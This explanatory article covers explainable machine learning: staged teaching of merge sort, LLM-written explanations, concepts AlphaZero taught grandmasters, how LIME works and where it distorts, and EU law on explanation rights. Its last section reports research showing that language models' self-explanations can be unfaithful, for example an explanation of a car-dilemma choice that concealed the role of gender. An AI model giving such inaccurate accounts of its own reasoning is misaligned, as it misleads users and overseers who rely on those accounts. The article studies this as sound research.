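If a program is too long to learn at once, people may be able to learn it in stages. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* tested this on online workers with no background in programming. They had to sort objects such as fruit by weight, with a balance scale that compared two at a time. The underlying program had learned merge sort, an efficient sorting method.

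Merge sort relies on two sorted rows being easy to combine. One compares the lightest remaining fruit in each row, moves the lighter one to a new row, and repeats. Eight pieces of fruit become four sorted pairs, then two rows of four, then a single row. This takes at most 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17 comparisons, while comparing every piece with every other takes 28.

Some people learned to merge before learning to sort, and others learned to sort first. Only some were shown explanations generated from the program's rules. Learning to merge first led to better comprehension, and some of the novices rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into smaller ones. People who also saw explanations adapted their strategies in ways that improved their performance.

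The proposed reason, which follows from the first bound, is that once a person has learned merging as a single concept, the definition of sorting becomes much shorter, leaving fewer possibilities to search. Shapiro's structured induction used small named parts to make programs readable, and here such parts made a program easier to learn. But a human teacher could teach merging before sorting without a machine, so the benefit of that order is not in itself evidence that the machine's explanations helped.

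### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting trials, people had to write templates for turning rules into English, and every new subject required new templates. In a 2025 trial, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work instead.

The task was to find a faulty connection in an electrical circuit by choosing where to test it. A good test divides the possible faults into two equal groups, so that either result rules out half. The researchers scored each test by how much it reduces entropy, the measure ID3 uses to choose attributes. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four reduces entropy by 1 bit, and one that splits them one and seven reduces it by 0.54 bits. They rescaled the scores for each problem so that the best available test scored 1 and a test that revealed nothing scored 0.

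A logic-learning program called Hopper first learned the strategy as a set of small programs. Language models specialized in code described these in English, and another model combined the descriptions into an explanation. Three language models then scored the candidate explanations. The researchers read the top quarter and chose explanations that were technically correct, because some high-scoring ones made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

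They recruited 150 people through the website Prolific and excluded six who had taken more than two minutes per problem on average. That left 144 in three groups:

- 40 learned by themselves.
- 62 received explanations written by the language models.
- 42 received short explanations written by experts.

Everyone practiced on electrical circuits and received feedback. Each person then answered 15 questions, five each on circuits, finding a blockage in water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list questions tested whether people could transfer the strategy, because choosing a test that halves the possibilities works well in all three subjects.

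The explanations had no significant effect in any of the three subjects (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists). This is the trial's main result because the researchers registered the analysis in advance. It does not rule out a small benefit, since a trial with groups of 40 and 62 has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.57 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones.

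Muggleton and colleagues also did a subgroup analysis, which they describe as exploratory. They divided people by their score on the first problem into a stronger group of 56 and a weaker group of 88. In the stronger group, people who had read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than both those who had learned alone (p = 0.046) and those who had read the language models' explanations (p = 0.038), by about one standard deviation in each case. People who had read the language models' explanations did no better than those who had learned alone.

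The subgroup results suggest what to test next but do not establish that short explanations help strong learners. A score on one problem is a rough measure of ability, and the 56 people were spread over three groups. For the other two subjects, the researchers had to divide the stronger people again by reading time. The experts' explanations then seemed to help slower readers on lists but faster readers on water pipes, and only on the difficult pipe problems. Testing enough subgroups is likely to produce a few such differences by chance. Both groups that received explanations also saw highlights in their feedback that the third group did not, so any benefit might have come partly from the highlights.

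The judges rated the language models' explanations above the handwritten templates from the Island Game and the sorting trial, and criticized the templates for lacking accessibility and educational value. Yet those templates had helped real learners in some conditions, and the language models' explanations had no detectable effect when people worked on circuits. The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the central rule, while the language models' were well organized but wordy. The judges were told to reward depth, creativity and detail, so a longer text could score well even if it gave readers more to remember.

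All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might write better explanations. Ratings by other language models would not be enough to show that the explanations are better.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Someone already knew every concept in these trials, from "grandparent" to merge sort, even if the participants didn't. Researchers in Michie's tradition had long hoped to teach experts something that nobody knew, and chess endgames were a natural choice because computers could work them out exactly. But experts struggled to understand what the programs learned, as Quinlan's tree had shown. Ai and colleagues describe a later attempt, in 1995, that limited each definition to about seven rules, the supposed capacity of short-term memory. It covered only endgames about a move from the end.

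Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that had reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers wanted concepts that guide a plan over several moves, so they used both the network and the search to find them.

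They began by comparing two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, one stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. Those positions probably required something that AlphaZero had learned late. For each one, the search produced a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. The researchers assumed that some concept explained the choice and that it corresponded to a direction v in the network's activations. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and a rejected one, they looked for the v that solves

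minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, and keeping it small leaves most of them at zero. The condition requires the chosen line to show at least as much of the concept as the rejected one throughout. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros satisfies the condition and has the smallest possible sum, so a working program must also demand some margin between the lines.)

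To check the method, the researchers used similar conditions to find concepts that people had already labeled. On new positions, the conditions held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for features used by the chess program Stockfish.

#### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors applied to only one position or represented something people already knew, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

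The second filter was for novelty. The researchers passed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the main layer they studied, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, and those from human games spanned 7,857. They then tried to rebuild each concept as a weighted sum of directions from each source:

novelty = (error using directions from human games) − (error using directions from AlphaZero's games)

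They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters.

A high score means that a concept is easier to express with patterns from AlphaZero's games than with patterns from human games. But people may still know the concept, because an experienced player may know an idea that rarely comes up in games. One concept that passed the filters involved moving a bishop to provoke a weakening pawn move, then retreating the bishop. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this idea is old. They considered a queen sacrifice several moves later to be new, and it worked only because the pawn had moved.

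#### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each was assigned three or four concepts and first tried to find the best move in four positions per concept. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those positions, without verbal explanation. Finally, they tried four new positions for each concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and the number of positions.

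| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse. But one of them gave only one more correct answer than before.

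The greater weakness is the lack of a control group. The second set of positions may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues note that difficulty varied. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as that the answer was often an unnatural-looking move, which would have helped them with any AlphaZero position. The researchers had ruled out this kind of explanation for the student network by also training it on random positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions with AlphaZero's lines would have provided the same check for people.

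For this reason, the study does not measure an explanatory effect in Ai and colleagues' sense. It compares the grandmasters with themselves, and they learned entirely from examples. It also avoids the problem of readable language. Schut and colleagues thought expressing such concepts might require new words, and relied instead on the grandmasters' ability to generalize from positions. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so without anyone writing them down.

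The scoring may also have understated how much the grandmasters learned. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, and the researchers counted these answers as wrong. The researchers suspect that some players understood the new idea but still chose a familiar strategy.

### Understanding and liking

Asking people whether they like an explanation is much easier than testing what they learned from it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* collected about 3,000 judgments and found no strong preference for shorter rules, although developers often assume they are better for readers. A short rule may seem incomplete. For example, someone may find "gentle cycle if the fabric is silk and the weight is under 400 grams" more convincing than "gentle cycle if the fabric is silk" because it offers two reasons. But if all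 silk needs the gentle cycle, following the longer rule will ruin heavier silk garments.

These judgments are about whether people accept a rule, so they don't conflict with the evidence that long programs are hard to learn. A person may find seven rules persuasive but be unable to apply them an hour later.

Studies of other formats, which Muggleton and colleagues reviewed in 2018, also differed in what they measured. In one from 2011, people judged decision trees to be more understandable than rules. Another study that year tested people's answers and found that they were most accurate, fastest and most confident with decision tables. People also found tables the easiest to use, so in that study their preference matched their performance. A 2016 study compared rules that each stand alone with rules that apply only when no earlier rule does. People who saw the independent rules described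 the classes about three times as accurately, in fewer words and less time.

In the AlphaZero study, grandmasters sometimes approved of the program's ideas without learning to apply them. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a position where the program gave up a pawn for space. After seeing its full plan, the grandmaster called a queen move in it "nice" and wrote, "Seems convincing to me." In a later position illustrating the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because the opponent could then try to keep a material advantage.

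## From readable concepts to explanations for users

Michie wanted people who studied a machine's report to learn a skill from it. Most people who receive an explanation from a computer today only want to know why a bank or phone company turned them down. Researchers in explainable AI, a field that grew quickly in the 2010s, still required explanations to be in readable language but usually no longer required the reader to learn the concept.

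### When the explanation was the mechanism

In the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, the same text could serve both kinds of reader. A doctor using MYCIN could ask why the program needed a piece of information, or how it had reached a conclusion. The program kept a record of the rules it applied and printed the relevant ones in English in response.

Suppose an expert system for laundry has two rules. A garment is delicate if its fabric is wool and it weighs under 400 grams, and a delicate garment gets the gentle cycle. When someone asks why her sweater got the gentle cycle, the system checks its record and prints that the sweater is delicate because it is wool and weighs 350 grams, which is under the 400-gram limit. The answer shows the rules that ran, rather than an explanation composed by a second program, so she can see the mistake if one of them is wrong. She also learns that the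 same limit applies to her other wool clothes.

Readers could still misunderstand the rules. PLANT/ds printed rules that joined conditions with "and", but it averaged those conditions. Clancey also pointed out that a rule does not include its author's reasons for writing it.

A neural network could also print a record of every multiplication and addition between the input and the answer. The record would be exact, but it might run to millions of lines, too many for anyone to use. Once developers chose such models for their accuracy, they needed a second program to write the explanation, and people no longer read the model's own computation. The second program could provide a surrogate for the whole model, the kind of explanation that Rudin rejects for high-stakes decisions, or it could explain only a single decision.

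### How LIME explains one prediction

The best-known method of the second kind is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They thought that an explanation could rarely be completely faithful to a model without being a complete description of it, so they asked only for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behavior on inputs close to the one in question. LIME uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals.

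1. LIME divides the input into parts that a person recognizes, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. Each part is either on or off. The model itself may use quite different features.
2. It makes altered copies of the input by switching off parts at random. In a text the word disappears, and in a photograph the patch turns gray.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability the model gives to the class in question.
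4. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. It fits a short linear formula to the model's answers, using at most K parts. The user sees these parts and their weights, usually as a bar chart.

The fifth step looks for the formula g that minimizes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the model's answer for a copy z, and z′ is the list of parts that are on in that copy. Explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 copies. For a large image network it took about ten minutes.

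An imaginary model reads film reviews and outputs the probability that the reviewer liked the film. For the review "Great, not bad", it outputs 0.9. There are only eight ways to keep or remove three words, so this example uses each combination once instead of drawing at random. D² is the number of missing words, and σ is set so that each missing word halves the weight.

| Words left | Model's answer | Weight | Formula's answer |
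|---|---|---|---|
| great, not, bad | 0.9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| not, bad | 0.7 | 1/2 | 0.63 |
| great, bad | 0.3 | 1/2 | 0.43 |
| great, not | 0.7 | 1/2 | 0.83 |
| great | 0.7 | 1/4 | 0.43 |
| not | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.63 |
| bad | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.23 |
| (none) | 0.5 | 1/8 | 0.23 |

The formula that fits best is

g = 0.23 + 0.2 × great + 0.4 × not + 0 × bad

A user would see "not" shown as the strongest sign of a good review, "great" given half as much weight, and "bad" given none. But deleting "bad" lowers the model's output from 0.9 to 0.7.

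### Where the distortion enters

The error in the example comes from the linear form. This model treats "not bad" as a phrase, so "bad" lowers the score by 0.4 when "not" is absent and raises it by 0.2 when "not" is present. A linear formula assigns only one number to each word, so it has to average the two effects, which cancel exactly at these weights. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the copies and showing the result to the user. Here the formula accounts for 71% of the weighted variation in the model's answers. A careful user could tell from that figure that the explanation leaves something out, but not what it leaves out.

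The size of the neighborhood also matters. The next table gives the formula's weights for the same review and model when a missing word reduces a copy's weight by more or less than half.

| Each missing word multiplies the weight by | great | not | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all copies count equally) | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Depending on σ, the user learns that "bad" counted against the review, made no difference or counted in its favor. Each of the three formulas is the best fit for its neighborhood, and the model is the same in all three cases. Nothing in the review indicates which neighborhood is right, and a user who sees only the bar chart doesn't know that someone chose a neighborhood.

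With real inputs, the chart also depends on chance. Twenty words have about a million on-off combinations, and 5,000 random copies cover less than half a percent of them, so a second run may produce a different chart. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

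The choice of parts affects how well an explanation can match the model. If someone had made "not bad" a single part, the formula 0.5 + 0.2 × great + 0.2 × "not bad" would have matched the model on every copy. As with Bloomfield's line, the problem becomes easy when a person supplies the right term. But some behavior doesn't correspond to any one part or set of parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no list of patches can express it. Photographs with gray holes are also unlike most of what an image model was trained on, so its outputs for them may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary pictures.

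### What LIME is good for

LIME became popular despite these weaknesses. Ribeiro and colleagues had good evidence that it helps people catch bad models, a task that does not require exact weights.

The first test of LIME used models that were readable to begin with, each using at most ten words per review, so the words that mattered to each model were known. LIME recovered over 90% of them. The test checks whether a word appears in the explanation but not whether its weight is right, so it would miss some of the faults in the example above.

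In a more practical case, a model sorted old newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test messages. The explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a fresh collection of web pages about the same subjects, the model's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0% on the web pages, although it had scored lower on the test messages. Online workers with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better version from explanations of a few messages. Others improved the worse model by striking out words that seemed irrelevant, in three rounds that took them about eleven minutes in total.

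In another trial, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and then the same pictures with LIME's explanations.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

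The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. A second look might have led some students to think of snow, but it is unlikely to account for such a large change. The students learned the machine's concept here from ten separate explanations because the concept was simple and every explanation pointed to the same thing.

### Explaining a concept and explaining a decision

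Michalski and Michie wanted to convey a whole concept to someone who would use it, such as a plant pathologist or an engineer checking a control system. LIME explains a single decision, and its reader may be someone who is affected by that decision but will never make one like it. One test of the first kind of explanation is whether the reader can use it to classify new cases. But someone refused a loan needs to know whether the refusal was correct, whether she can contest it and what she could change.

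Each kind of explanation can conceal a failure that the other would reveal. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least €2,000 a month, except in one district, where it requires €3,000. It refuses an applicant from that district who earns €2,500. If she asks why, the lender can truthfully say that she would have been approved with €3,000, and she could verify this by applying again after a raise. But the lender can leave out that €2,500 would have been enough in any other district. Every refused applicant in the district could receive a true explanation like this without learning that the district has its own threshold, which anyone who read the whole rule would see.

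A surrogate for the whole model can fail in the opposite way, because it can match the model closely on average and still be wrong about a small group. If the surrogate were the single line "approve if income is at least €2,000", this applicant would wrongly conclude that the lender had approved her. An explanation fitted to her own case would at least have started from the lender's actual decision to reject her.

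Ribeiro and colleagues tried to give people an overall view of a model by choosing a few explanations of single decisions for them to read. Their procedure scores each feature by the square root of the total weight it receives across all explanations, then adds cases one at a time so that the chosen cases cover as much of the total score as possible. In the newsgroup trial, cases chosen this way helped people more than random cases did. But the score favors features that appear in many explanations. A feature with a weight of 1 in four explanations scores 2, while one with the same weight in 900 scores 30. When there are many features and only a few cases are shown, the reader may never see a case in which the district mattered. TREPAN neglects small groups for much the same reason when it expands its tree.

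### What the law asks for

European courts have had to decide what kind of explanation people are entitled to. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit too low. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet Austria told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

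An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. A customer might know that age, address and sex each count for a third of her score, but she still couldn't tell what value the company gave her on any of them or which one lowered it.

The court in Vienna that had to enforce the decision asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. In effect, the expert was asking for the record of an expert system, which sets out the actual mechanism.

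The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set a different standard on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Communicating an algorithm alone does not meet this standard because it is not concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a law firm's account of the case, also covers whether a company must disclose the algorithm itself.

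The Court wants explanations to be comprehensible as well as readable, in the terms used since the 1980s, since most customers could read a formula without being able to apply it. The words "actually applied" also exclude a reason that merely sounds sensible. But the Vienna court had thought that only the expert's full list would let anyone verify the company's account, and a short description in plain language is harder to check. The Court's answer was that a company objecting that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the national court, which then weighs how much the customer may see. National law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The Court did not decide what this customer should receive, because it interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national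 court.

Telling people what would have changed the result gives them something they can act on, and it doesn't require revealing the formula. But it also allows a company to answer selectively, as in the lending example, where the company mentions income and omits the district. Such an answer probably wouldn't satisfy the duty to explain which data the company used and how, but the customer can't complain about the omission without knowing about it.

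Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under certain conditions, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must provide these explanations.

- The deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those under its second point.
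- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a customer like the one in Austria would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 may mainly extend that right to decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing.

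It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many rules for high-risk systems. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, also shows the general date as unchanged. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so formally it has applied since August.

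However, the postponed provisions include the section that classifies systems as high-risk, which now applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then no system is legally "high-risk" and nobody can invoke Article 86, while an applicant could answer that the Article refers directly to the list in Annex III. The amendments do not settle this. They also exempt systems in use before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for those intended for public authorities. A private lender that keeps its current system unchanged may therefore not owe anyone an explanation under the Act even after 2027, though its duties under the GDPR remain.

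### Models that give their own reasons

A language model can answer a question and then give its reasons in fluent English, without a second program. Expert systems also explained their answers, but they did so by printing the rules they had used. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match the calculation behind the answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how a model decided, from plausible ones, which sound reasonable to people. It cites a 2024 study by Madsen and colleagues that found low faithfulness across the models they tested.

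One way to test an explanation's faithfulness is to change something in the question and see whether the answer and the explanation change together. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model gives an answer and explains that staying late seems generous. The paper then adds the word "secretly" to the sentence. If this changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. An explanation is unfaithful if it cites the secrecy as a reason when the answer stayed the same.

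In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticize tests that alter one thing at a time, because a model's decisions may depend on combinations. They also object to inserting words at random, which can produce questions that would never arise in practice. They instead test whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do next.

1. A model receives a question from real data, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. It gives a yes-or-no answer and an explanation.
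2. The researchers pick a second case from the same data that differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first question, the answer and the second question, and predicts the first model's answer to the second.
4. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it.
5. The researchers ask the first model the second question and check both predictions.

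The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% with them, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 27%. A gain of 100% would mean that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

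Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five predictors guessed the models' answers. For every model, seeing its explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%. Explanations that other models wrote for the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is the best evidence against the view that self-explanations are only plausible stories, because a story based on common sense should help equally whichever model writes it.

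The same results show that the explanations leave a lot out. Even the best models' explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. In some cases, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, every predictor was wrong after reading the explanation. The rate of these cases was 15.1% for the smallest model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one such case, a self-driving car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Someone who read only GPT-5.2's first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that gender mattered.

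When models predicted people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the second case differed in education as when it did not. Differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect on the rate, so the overall pattern does not suggest that models mainly conceal prejudice, as this example might. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

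Some of the apparent contradictions may also be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations partly because they ignore this. Mayne and colleagues asked each model each question only once. Two models' answers to the car problem are unlikely to have changed in the same way by chance, but the overall rates could include many cases in which a model would have changed its answer anyway. Repeating each question would show how many. *From Plausible to Actionable* also cites evidence that asking a model for explanations can make its answers less accurate. If so, a model asked to explain its decision does not behave quite as it would if it weren't asked.

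The readers in this test were also language models, so the results do not show how well a patient or a loan applicant would predict a model's answers from the same text.

A model's reasons are easier to check if it states them as changes that would have altered its answer, which is the kind of information the Court of Justice suggested. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models propose small edits to a text and then tested whether the edits changed their answers. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the success rate. That trend cannot continue for long, since a model that started at 50% would pass 100% after five doublings. Mayne and colleagues found a steady improvement with size in one family of open models but no clear trend among commercial ones, so size may help only up to a point.

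A bank that uses a language model to assess applications could run the same check before it writes to a customer. If the model's output states that an income of €3,000 would have changed the result, the bank can test this by resubmitting the application with that income. This would catch a false statement, but it would not reveal that a different address would also have changed the result unless someone thought to try one.
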